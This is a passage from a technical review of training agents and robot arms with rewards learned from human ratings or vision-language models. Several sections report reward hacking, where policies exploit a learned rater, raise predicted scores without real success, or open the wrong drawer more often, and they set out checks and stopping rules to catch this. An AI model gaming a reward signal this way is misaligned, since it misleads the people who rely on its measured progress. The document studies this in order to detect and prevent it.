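Suppose the learned rater gives exploring +0.6, but the person would by now give it −0.3. In Find Treasure, the agent then loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points for each unnecessary step of exploring, instead of the 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 it would lose with the person. Its incentive to stop exploring and head for the treasure is therefore less than a third as strong.

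Pref-GUIDE's five-second windows don't prevent this. They keep early and late standards from mixing in the training data, but the finished model is as fixed as GUIDE's. Neither study brought participants back to rate the improved agents, so neither directly measured how outdated the learned raters became. Pref-GUIDE Voting still did best over automated phases of 50 minutes, which suggests outdated praise wasn't a severe problem in these mazes.

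A rising average predicted rating may mean that a frozen model no longer matches the person it replaced. If the person rates by advantage, their average rating stays near zero however good the agent gets, because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. The frozen model's average still rises as the agent does more of what the person used to praise. But the average would also rise if the person had a fixed standard and the agent met it more often. Only new ratings from the person can distinguish these cases. If the standard has moved, the model needs retraining with more weight on recent ratings.

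### Behaviour missing from the ratings

GUIDE trains its learned rater on a person's ratings of an unskilled agent, then uses it to score the same agent as it becomes more skilled. If the treasure was in view in only 5% of the 960 or so training samples from a maze session, the learned rater has about 48 examples of how the person rated an approach to it, probably from a handful of episodes.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested the opposite gap. Their model scores a robot's progress from video and is normally trained on behaviour ranging from nearly expert to random. When they trained it only on expert videos, some of them partly reversed, it gave inflated scores to situations that merely looked close to the goal. Robots trained on those scores were much more likely to collect high ratings without doing the task.

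They also found that all the models they reviewed missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave moderate scores to a robot that was near its target or lined up with it but hadn't finished. The partly hidden map in Find Treasure can cause similar errors, since an agent can look close to the treasure when a wall separates them.

One way to detect unfamiliar behaviour is to train several networks on the same ratings, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and differ elsewhere. The system can ask the person about the cases where they differ most.

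If the person isn't available, the system can use a cautious reward, such as the average prediction minus the standard deviation. Predictions of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3 average +0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the agent would receive −0.23. But this penalises unfamiliar places, which an agent needs to visit if it hasn't yet found the treasure.

### Higher ratings without more success

An agent that searches for high predicted ratings also finds the model's mistakes. Suppose 20 actions all deserve a rating of +0.2, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the 20 predictions will be about +0.57 on average. An agent that picks this action gains nothing, although its predicted rating has nearly tripled. (This differs from a positive circuit, which can arise even when the model predicts a generous person's ratings perfectly.)

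Researchers call the result over-optimisation or reward hacking, and first studied it closely in language models and image generators. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) summarises the classic pattern, in which a trusted measure of quality declines as training continues to raise the learned reward.

Recent work on robots that learn from images has found several versions of this problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model scored an agent learning to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, as scored by their models, with true success. When perceived success was high and true success low, the robot was exploiting the model, but when both were low, the scores were usually too flat or noisy to learn from. Giving the learned rater more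 weight might help with flat scores but would make exploitation worse.

Luo and colleagues studied a case that is harder to notice, because true success rises too. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a published model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. For comparison, they trained other copies of the arm on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They ran each kind of training five times:

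| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on true task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The problem also appeared on a physical arm, in tests of three policies from each kind of training, with 40 attempts per policy. Policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on true completion.

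Anyone watching only the success rate would have concluded that the training was working. Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The model looked accurate overall because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and these were easy to mark down.

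A standard result explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training maximises the reward *r* but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy then gives each possible run τ a probability of

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. The model scored wrong-drawer runs slightly lower than successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64, but the average for all runs was only 0.32. Training therefore increased both outcomes and reduced attempts that did very little.

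If every run with the same outcome had that outcome's average score, a β of 0.5 would give 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the measured 27% and 25%. Because β was chosen to fit the measured figures, this rough calculation shows only that a single value can account for both increases.

Researchers can therefore run a check before training. They score the untrained policy's runs, group them by outcome, and look for any kind of failure that scores higher than the runs it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict whether wrong-object failures would increase, and they were right in all nine cases. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one full training run.

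In one task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer's scores raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the flagged arrangement and cut it from 18% to zero in the other two.

Training less aggressively only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. The effective fix was to change the images that Robometer scored. After each run, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place in the simulator, then took new pictures for Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This fix requires a simulator, or at least a way to edit the images convincingly.

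In Find Treasure, a learned rater that gives higher ratings to fast searching would raise the share of runs that find the treasure, but also the share that hurry past the corridor leading to it. The task reward gives GUIDE some protection that the robot arm lacked, since the arm's only reward was Robometer's scores. Once GUIDE's agent finds the treasure regularly, the +10 task reward helps offset the learned rater's mistakes.

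A simple precaution is to clip predictions to the range from −1 to +1. The person could only give ratings within that range with the mouse, but a network can predict values outside it. In Find Treasure, a mistaken prediction of +1.5 would give a pointless step a net reward of +0.5.

### One person's blind spots

A rater's consistent mistakes are the easiest for a network to learn. If a participant marks the agent down whenever it turns back, even from a dead end, the learned rater will copy this habit. Testing it on held-out ratings won't expose the problem, because those ratings contain the same mistake.

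*LEMUR* (2026) shows how strongly one rater's preferences can shape an agent. Two of the researchers compared clips of a simulated running animal. One was told to prefer fast movement, and the other calm movement with little effort. Each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. The agent trained on the first researcher's answers ran with long, bounding strides, while the other agent crouched low and covered less ground. The researchers intended this difference, but an agent could pick up a rater's unintended habits in the same way.

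Asking a second person to rate some of the same clips can reveal a blind spot. A clip is suspicious when the learned rater agrees with the person who trained it but the second person disagrees with both. A majority vote helps only if most of the other raters don't share the blind spot.

A second model does not necessarily help either. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with RoboReward-8B, another published scoring model. It gave attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score as successes, 0.95, and training on its scores also made both more common.

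### What scripted raters leave out

Most scripted raters respond immediately, never lose concentration and keep to one standard. The hand-written dense reward for GUIDE's mazes was of this kind.

B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning from clip comparisons, introduced less perfect scripted raters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes five types and adapts them to judgements of single clips:

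- A stochastic rater chooses at random but favours the clip with the higher task reward, so it errs most often on close pairs.
- A myopic rater gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- A mistaken rater reverses a fixed share of its answers.
- A skipping rater leaves some pairs unanswered.
- An equal-preference rater calls two clips equal if their task rewards are similar.

These raters all respond without delay and apply the same standard throughout a session. That is reasonable for comparisons of recorded clips, but delayed responses and shifting standards are two of the main difficulties with live ratings.

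*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) tests how much labelling error its method can tolerate. The rater labels 25-step clips of a simulated robot with the name of a movement, such as running, or as irrelevant. A program usually supplied 1,400 labels. Performance fell when 10% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, it fell significantly when the researchers tested the learned movements without further training. Further training on the true task reward improved the movements in every condition, so results after that stage are weaker evidence of how wrong labels affect the method.

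A tolerance for 50% random errors in this experiment wouldn't carry over to good-or-bad ratings. The robots had five possible labels. If the wrong ones were spread evenly, the right label would still be four times as common as any other. With only two labels, 50% errors would leave no information at all. Random errors are also easier to average out than a person's systematic ones. (The term "myopic" needs care too, because Hussonnois and colleagues use it for a rater who gives less weight to the end of a clip, the reverse of the definition above.)

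They also compared the program with members of the research team, who gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes on a navigation task and disagreed with the program on 30% of them. One cause was that people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target area, which the program rejected. Such disagreements cluster around borderline cases, unlike errors that a program inserts at random.

A scripted rater that always chooses the clip with the higher total task reward can disagree with people even when it makes no errors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a test with five volunteers in which most preferred the lower-reward clip in some pairs, because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. The screen showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls, which should have made the volunteers agree with a scripted rater more often.

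How much this matters for the trained agent varies. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports only a small performance gap between agents trained on simulated ratings and on human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human preferences on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the scripted rater and 75.5 with people. Most of the gap came from one dataset of a simulated walking robot, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Across the other six, the average difference was less than one point. (Two of the seven rows have identical scripted results, 57.6 ± 5.4, so one may be a copying error.)

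In both *LEMUR* and the study by Hussonnois and colleagues, the human raters were the researchers themselves rather than typical users. *LEMUR* acknowledges that its test shows feasibility and doesn't measure how non-experts behave.

A more realistic scripted rater for the mazes could give the rating

$$f_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(c\, g_{t-d} - b_t + n_t\big)$$

Here $g_{t-d}$ is the hand-written dense reward from *d* steps earlier, and *c* scales it to the mouse's range. The standard $b_t$ follows the agent's recent average, so it rises as the agent improves, and $n_t$ is slowly changing noise that imitates an inattentive rater's hand movements. The result is clipped to between −1 and +1. Researchers could choose a different delay, drift and noise level for each simulated person, then check that the ratings resemble those in GUIDE's recordings. The simulated rater would still be a simplification,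 but a method that fails with it is unlikely to do well with people.

### Q-OIL's ranking test

Researchers often use a scripted person only to find out which method works best. The script then doesn't need to predict each response, as long as it ranks the methods correctly. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this for takeovers when they introduced the learning method Q-OIL.

Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated robot tasks, lifting an object and moving a can. This made 48 training runs. The researchers ranked the methods by their final success rates, then repeated the experiment with three scripted supervisors:

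- One took over more often when the robot had made little progress over a recent stretch of steps.
- One took over when the robot's current action was poor.
- One took over at random, about as often as people did.

The progress-based supervisor put the six methods in exactly the same order as the four people. The other two did not.

Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so a random order has a 1 in 720 chance of matching. With three scripted supervisors, the chance that at least one matches is about 1 in 240. The match is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but it is weaker evidence than those odds suggest.

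Three of the six methods were closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation component, and a method equivalent to Q-OIL with its exploration bonus set to zero. Two others failed to learn in the time allowed, so their relative ranking may mean little. The researchers also based Q-OIL and the progress-based supervisor on the same observations of how people take over.

The human ranking is uncertain too. If each of the five neighbouring pairs in the ranking had an independent 80% chance of coming out the same way with four new people, the whole order would repeat only 33% of the time. Even a perfect imitation of human supervisors would then probably not match it exactly.

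The progress-based supervisor was poor at predicting individual takeovers. On data not used to tune it, it identified 61% of the moments when people took over, but only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers were correct, compared with 8.4% for random guessing. It may still rank methods well despite these errors, but two tasks and six methods are too few to rely on it for new ones.

The experiment gives better evidence that the choice of scripted supervisor matters. HIL, the learning method from HIL-SERL, did better with random takeovers than with takeovers triggered by poor actions. HG-DAgger, which imitates the person's corrections, benefited from takeovers triggered by poor actions. A laboratory that used only one of these scripts could easily have chosen the wrong method to develop.

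Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test for live ratings. GUIDE's study compared only three methods, which is too few for such a test because a random ranking of three methods would be right one time in six.

### A checking routine

Researchers should first check the learned rater before the person leaves, by having it score the held-out last two minutes of the human phase. They should compare its predictions with the person's ratings and also sort the episodes by outcome, as Luo and colleagues did. For Find Treasure, the groups might be finding the treasure, searching without finding it, circling and standing still. If circling scores above the average across all episodes, the learned rater isn't ready to replace the person. Two minutes contain only about eight full-length episodes, so researchers may need to run the current agent for longer and label the extra episodes themselves.

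During the automated phase, researchers should test the agent every few minutes and plot its average predicted rating per step beside its true success rate. A total per episode would fall as the agent reached the treasure sooner, because shorter episodes contain fewer ratings.

| Predicted rating | True success | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Training is working, or a plausible-looking failure is growing too | Count each kind of failure |
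| Rising | Flat or falling | The agent is exploiting the learned rater, or the praise is outdated | Reduce its weight and ask the person to return |
| Flat | Flat | The ratings are too weak or noisy to learn from | Collect more or clearer ratings |
| Flat or falling | Rising | The agent is learning from the task reward despite the ratings | Phase out the learned rater |

True success has to be measured on the task itself or judged by a person watching, because another model's estimate can be wrong. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to close a laptop, using predicted video to calculate the reward. The reward kept rising, but a classifier's estimate of success, based on the same kind of predicted video, peaked after about 9 to 11 updates and then fell. The researchers suspected that the prediction model had become unreliable for the changed policy.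 On the real robot, training had raised success from 22% to 68%, so the falling estimate alone would have been a poor reason to reject the method.

Comparing several copies of the learned rater, trained from different random starting values, can reveal problems between tests. If their predictions differ twice as much on the latest episodes as on the held-out ratings, the agent has probably moved into unfamiliar situations. Agreement is less informative because all the copies learned from the same person.

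The person should also return briefly, perhaps for one minute in every ten, and rate without seeing the predictions. In a maze, a minute gives 120 ratings but only about 20 separate judgements, if the person forms a new opinion every three seconds. If the differences between the person's judgements and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference has a standard error of 0.5/√20 = 0.11. One visit could therefore be enough to detect a shift of about 0.25, but not one of 0.1.

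Each visit should include a few clips that the person rated during the human phase. If the person now rates those clips lower, their standard has changed. If they rate the old clips the same but disagree with the model about new behaviour, the model is failing on unfamiliar situations.

Finally, the researchers should choose a stopping rule before training starts. With 100 episodes per test, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A reasonable rule is therefore to stop using the learned rater if success is at least 15 points below its best level in two tests in a row, then go back to the best saved agent. The rule should also apply if a harmful kind of failure increases by 15 points, even if success is still rising. Before going back to the saved agent, the researchers should retest it on new episodes, because the highest of many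 results is partly luck. At normal speed, 100 maze episodes can take 25 minutes, so the tests need to run on parallel copies of the game.

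## Replacing the person with a pretrained vision-language model

GUIDE's learned rater needs about ten minutes of a person's ratings for every new task. A vision-language model (VLM) can replace most of those ratings. It is a neural network trained on large collections of images and text, so it can answer written questions about pictures. A designer gives the VLM a task description and images of the agent, and a program turns the VLM's answers into a reward.

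### Four forms of answer

The simplest form measures how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP, a widely used model, converts the agent's current image into a list of numbers *u*, and a sentence such as "the agent is at the treasure" into a list *v* of the same length. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such rewards as often noisy. They depend heavily on the sentence's wording and on how closely the agent's images resemble the model's training images. The map of a half-explored maze probably resembles few of those.

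A second option is to prompt a larger model for a score. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a reward model on such absolute ratings, which makes it the method closest to live scalar feedback.

The third form is a comparison. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed a model two images of the agent, asked it to describe how well each met the goal, then gave it that description and asked which image was better. A reward network was trained on the answers using the formula Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons. On seven simulated tasks, this worked better than similarity rewards or direct scores, and on six of them it matched or beat comparisons that a program computed from the true task reward.

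Direct scoring failed badly on the drawer-opening task. The vision-language model gave most images a score of 0, so the reward network learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem because one of two poor images is often slightly better than the other.

The first three forms don't show when the agent made progress unless the model judges many separate moments. In the fourth form, the model identifies the furthest phase of the task that the agent reached and when the agent first reached it.

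### A surgical study that changed the form of the answer

Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, wanted robots to learn from failed attempts. With a sparse reward, an attempt that lifts a needle and then drops it earns no more than one that never touches it. Their method works as follows:

1. Before training begins, the researchers record 960 attempts across five simulated tasks.
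2. For each attempt, a program arranges seven pictures. Six show the attempt in order, and one shows what changed between start and finish.
3. GPT-5.4 receives the pictures, a task description and an ordered list of phases, such as approach, grasp, lift and success. It returns the furthest phase, the interval in which the robot first reached it, and its own confidence.
4. The program discards answers that show no progress, give no usable time or have a confidence below 0.7.
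5. For the remaining attempts, it adds credit to the recorded rewards around the time of arrival.

A grasp earns 0.20 in total, a lift 0.55 and a success 0.90. The program estimates when the robot first reaches each stage and spreads that stage's credit evenly over the steps within ten of the estimate. If the estimate for first lifting the needle is step 40, each of the 21 steps from 30 to 50 gains 0.55/21 = 0.026. Only the first time counts, so grasping and dropping the needle repeatedly in a recorded attempt earns no extra credit.

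The robot first imitates the recorded actions, giving the most weight to actions near an arrival. It then practises with the ordinary sparse reward while still learning from the recordings.

To test the form of the answer, Liuchen and colleagues compared these phase-and-arrival answers with a single overall score per attempt. The model, pictures, recorded attempts and number of requests were the same. These are the success rates, averaged over eight seeds:

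| Task | Single score | Phase and arrival | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 90.0% | 93.8% | 3.8 |
| Picking up a needle | 82.0% | 85.4% | 3.4 |
| Transferring a peg | 68.0% | 73.4% | 5.4 |
| Inserting a shunt | 58.0% | 78.0% | 20.0 |
| Pulling gauze | 86.0% | 90.6% | 4.6 |
| Average | 76.8% | 84.2% | 7.4 |

More than half of the average gain comes from one task, inserting the shunt. The gain on the other four tasks averages 4.3 points, and the results don't include the spread between seeds, so some of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

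The timing seems to matter more than the name of the phase. In a separate test on needle picking, the full method succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 56.2% when it rewarded the phase alone and left out the timing and the weights based on it. Imitation mattered even more, since removing it lowered the success rate to 12.6%. The model's answers therefore help mainly by selecting which recorded actions to copy, whereas GUIDE uses ratings as a reward for whatever the agent does next.

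### The cost of the model's mistakes

In another experiment, Liuchen and colleagues replaced the model's answers with perfect phase labels from the simulator. They also tested other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Average success |
|---|---|
| Perfect phase labels | 88.6% |
| Phase and arrival from GPT-5.4 | 75.2% |
| CLIP similarity, same seven pictures | 52.1% |
| CLIP similarity, one view | 44.0% |
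| Comparisons of two attempts | 35.0% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Sparse task reward only | 12.3% |

The model's mistakes lowered the result by 13.4 points compared with perfect labels. This experiment used a different training budget, so its 75.2% isn't comparable with the 84.2% above.

The gap between phase answers and CLIP similarity comes partly from how the robot learns from them. When the researchers gave CLIP the same imitation and credit procedure in a further experiment, it reached 76.0%, against 84.8% for phase answers. (The paper calls this experiment and the single-score one independent, but phase answers have identical success rates in both on four of the five tasks, so the two may share training runs.) CLIP also beat comparisons here, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite, so no form of answer is best in every setting.

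GPT-5.4's individual answers were often wrong. Depending on the task, it identified the exact phase for 33% to 58% of attempts and came within one phase for 73% to 91%. Its estimated arrival time was off by 8 to 25 steps on average. An error of one phase usually changes the credit without making a failed attempt look like a success, which may explain why the robots still learned.

The recorded attempts mattered at least as much as the model that judged them. A model can't identify a useful lift if no recorded attempt contains one. The main experiments used attempts by robots that had trained on a hand-written dense reward, which this feedback is meant to make unnecessary. Average success was 84.8% with these recordings, 73.3% with attempts by robots trained only on the sparse reward, and 33.7% with random movements.

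### From simulation to a physical robot

On a physical robot arm holding a surgical instrument, the researchers tested only block picking from start to finish. Each version learned from the same recordings, followed by 100 steps of practice, and then made 20 attempts:

| Credit | Successes | Drops | Failed grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, placed around the arrival | 18 of 20 | 1 | 1 |
| A score for each frame | 11 of 20 | 5 | 4 |
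| Phase, spread over the whole attempt | 6 of 20 | 6 | 8 |

If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 11 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap between 11 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The results again suggest that knowing the phase helps little if the credit goes to the wrong steps.

GPT-5.4 also judged 45 videos of people operating the robot on three tasks. It matched a human's label for the exact phase in 71% of the videos, and for whether the attempt succeeded in 41 of the 45. Peg transfer was the hardest task because its phases look alike from a single camera.

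### When success and failure look alike

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in comparisons. Their model made more mistakes, and more often reported no difference, when two images showed nearly the same progress. An agent that has almost mastered a task mostly produces such pairs. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. The most consistent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the better image more than 70% of the time on every task, while guessing would give 50%.

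Reference pictures can make a model's judgements more accurate. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a model whether a simulated robot had closed a tap. Its accuracy was 42% without pictures of the completed task and 100% with them. Accuracy also depended on the position of the robot's arm. When the arm was close to where an expert's would be, the model classified every success and failure correctly. When the arm was elsewhere, the model answered "success" for 20% of successes and 20% of failures, so its answers gave no information about whether the tap was closed.

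VLMeg queries the model only when the agent comes close to matching a generated video of success, and then submits only the most similar image. This reduced the number of queries and made the answers more accurate. In the VLMeg experiments, robots trained with GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 performed much better than those trained with a small open model, so results from weaker models may understate what newer ones can do.

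Reporting a false success usually does more harm than missing a real one, because it rewards the agent for failing. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) therefore prioritizes precision, the share of reported successes that are real. Both of its reward models performed poorly on one group of tasks, and training improved the robot least on those tasks.

### World-Env's trained judge

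*World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The policy had already learned from five demonstrations per task. LLaVA, an older VLM, judged from the predicted video whether the robot had completed the task.

They tried two versions of this judge. The first simply asked LLaVA for a yes or no. The second added a reward head, a small network that converts LLaVA's internal features into a probability of success. The reward head learned from demonstrations and from the policy's own runs in an ordinary simulator, with a label on every frame for whether the task was complete. They also trained the video model with and without extra runs that included failures. The table shows success rates on four groups of tasks:

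| Training | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.0% | 74.2% | 84.2% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Prompted judge | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.2% | 42.2% | 64.8% |
| Prompted judge, extra runs | 79.8% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 44.6% | 71.2% |
| Reward head | 68.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 43.8% | 65.9% |
| Reward head, extra runs | 86.4% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 57.8% | 79.6% |

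Even with the extra runs, the prompted judge made the robot perform worse than before on three of the four groups. The reward head raised the average by 8.5 points when the video model had learned from the extra runs but by only 1.1 without them, evidently because even a good judge helps little when the video it judges is unrealistic.

The reward head also controls when the robot stops, which complicates the comparison. When the original policy had to keep moving until the step limit, its average success fell from 75% to 63%, because it sometimes undid a finished task. If the prompted judge stopped the robot too late, some of its poor results came from the late stops rather than from its rewards.

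*DenseReward* (2026) also supports training the judge on robot data. Its purpose-built reward model had an average error of 0.081 when predicting progress, compared with about 0.29 for two general models. Training requires labels, however, so people may still have to do some of the work. World-Env could take its labels from a simulator, but on a physical robot a person would usually have to provide them.

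### EvoHIL's updated classifier

A trained judge can also become outdated when the scene changes. *EvoHIL* addresses this with a success classifier that keeps learning during training. The classifier is a small image network, not a VLM, but its correction method could apply to a VLM's reward head.

The operator confirms when the robot has succeeded. Each confirmed image becomes an example of success, and every other image becomes a provisional example of failure. The classifier's own predictions never count as examples of success, so it can't learn to repeat its false alarms. The system tests each new version of the classifier on held-out images and, only if it passes, moves the current classifier a tenth of the way towards it.

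In one task, a robot arm pushed a piece of candy while the scene changed twice. The updated classifier finished with about 96% agreement with the operator's confirmations, compared with 46% for the original, which is no better than guessing on this measure. On a longer task, putting away a medicine box, agreement was 91% for the updated classifier and 40% for the original.

These figures don't measure true accuracy, because if the operator forgets to confirm a success, the system treats it as a failure in both training and scoring. The robots' success rates are better evidence that updating helped. Under changed lighting, EvoHIL succeeded at 93% of candy pushes and 73% of medicine-box attempts, compared with 70% and 47% for a version without the updates.

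### Compared with one person's learned rater

Neither approach is clearly cheaper now. The 960 requests in the surgical study cost about $7.20, or a tenth of a cent per picture. At that price, judging all 1,200 three-image samples from ten minutes in GUIDE's maze would cost about $4, and another 50 minutes about $19. GUIDE paid each participant $20 for a session covering three tasks. Once trained, though, GUIDE's learned rater can score any number of steps at almost no cost.

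The learned rater is also faster than a large VLM, which may take too long to answer between two half-second steps. The surgical study avoided this problem by making all its VLM requests before training, and VLMeg makes at most one request per episode. A late answer from a VLM is easier to use than a late rating from a person, because the answer can be matched to the exact pictures it refers to.

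A VLM can rate a new task as soon as someone describes it, provided that success is visible in the images, but its accuracy is hard to predict. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 models scored progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 robot videos. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by an average of 0.37 on one set of videos and 1.49 on another. A person can rate an unusual task without having to describe it, but a model trained on ten minutes of those ratings has learned only from the behaviour that the person saw.

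The two raters also apply different standards. A learned rater copies one person, including their habits and any change of mind during the session. A VLM with fixed instructions doesn't become stricter as the agent improves. Part of its standard comes from the designer, who in the surgical study listed the phases and assigned a lift a value of 0.55. The rest comes from the model's training data, and Wang and colleagues warn that biases in that data could pass into the agent's behaviour.

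Some evidence suggests that a VLM's standards overlap with people's. *See2Refine* (2026) used a VLM's ratings to train a system that designs vehicle signals, such as moving eyes or a light bar. People then rated the new signals nearly 8% higher on average than those from the untrained system, although some people rated more strictly than others. An average improvement doesn't show that the signals suited any particular person, and a rater trained on that person's own judgements should be better at assessing this.

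### Human labels against model labels

No study appears to have compared a VLM directly with a rater trained on live ratings. The closest test is by Lee and colleagues, who trained a physical robot arm with rewards from a person or from one of two models. RoboReward-8B is their own model, trained on 45,000 scored robot episodes, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a model that Google trained for reasoning about robots. They tested each policy 20 times per task:

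| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person clearly did better than Gemini. The person also did better than RoboReward-8B on both tasks, but with 20 attempts each, either lead could be due to chance. The rewards also differed in form, since the person marked only success or failure and the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

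The person in this experiment gave one label at the end of each episode, so the experiment doesn't show how a VLM would compare with GUIDE's ratings at every step. This labeling also took much less human work than live rating. Training lasted 6,000 steps, in episodes of up to 70 steps, so the person may have given only about a hundred labels.

### What remains for a person to do

Someone still has to describe the task and decide what counts as progress. VLMeg also needs three to five videos of an expert for each task. On a physical arm, it replaced the key an operator presses to report success, but people still took over when the robot went wrong. A different team, Liu and colleagues, automated the takeovers using a single demonstration but labelled successes by hand.

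A person also has to check the model's answers before and during training, especially when it labels an attempt a success. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, even RoboReward-8B scored attempts on the wrong drawer as highly as real successes.

VLMeg's model was reliable when the robot looked like an expert and useless when it didn't, whereas GUIDE's learned rater trains on a beginner's behaviour. This suggests that a person could rate the early, clumsy attempts and a VLM could take over once the agent regularly comes close to success. Nobody seems to have tried this. The person would still need to judge some later attempts, because near-misses are the most common failures at that stage and the ones a VLM is most likely to mistake for successes.
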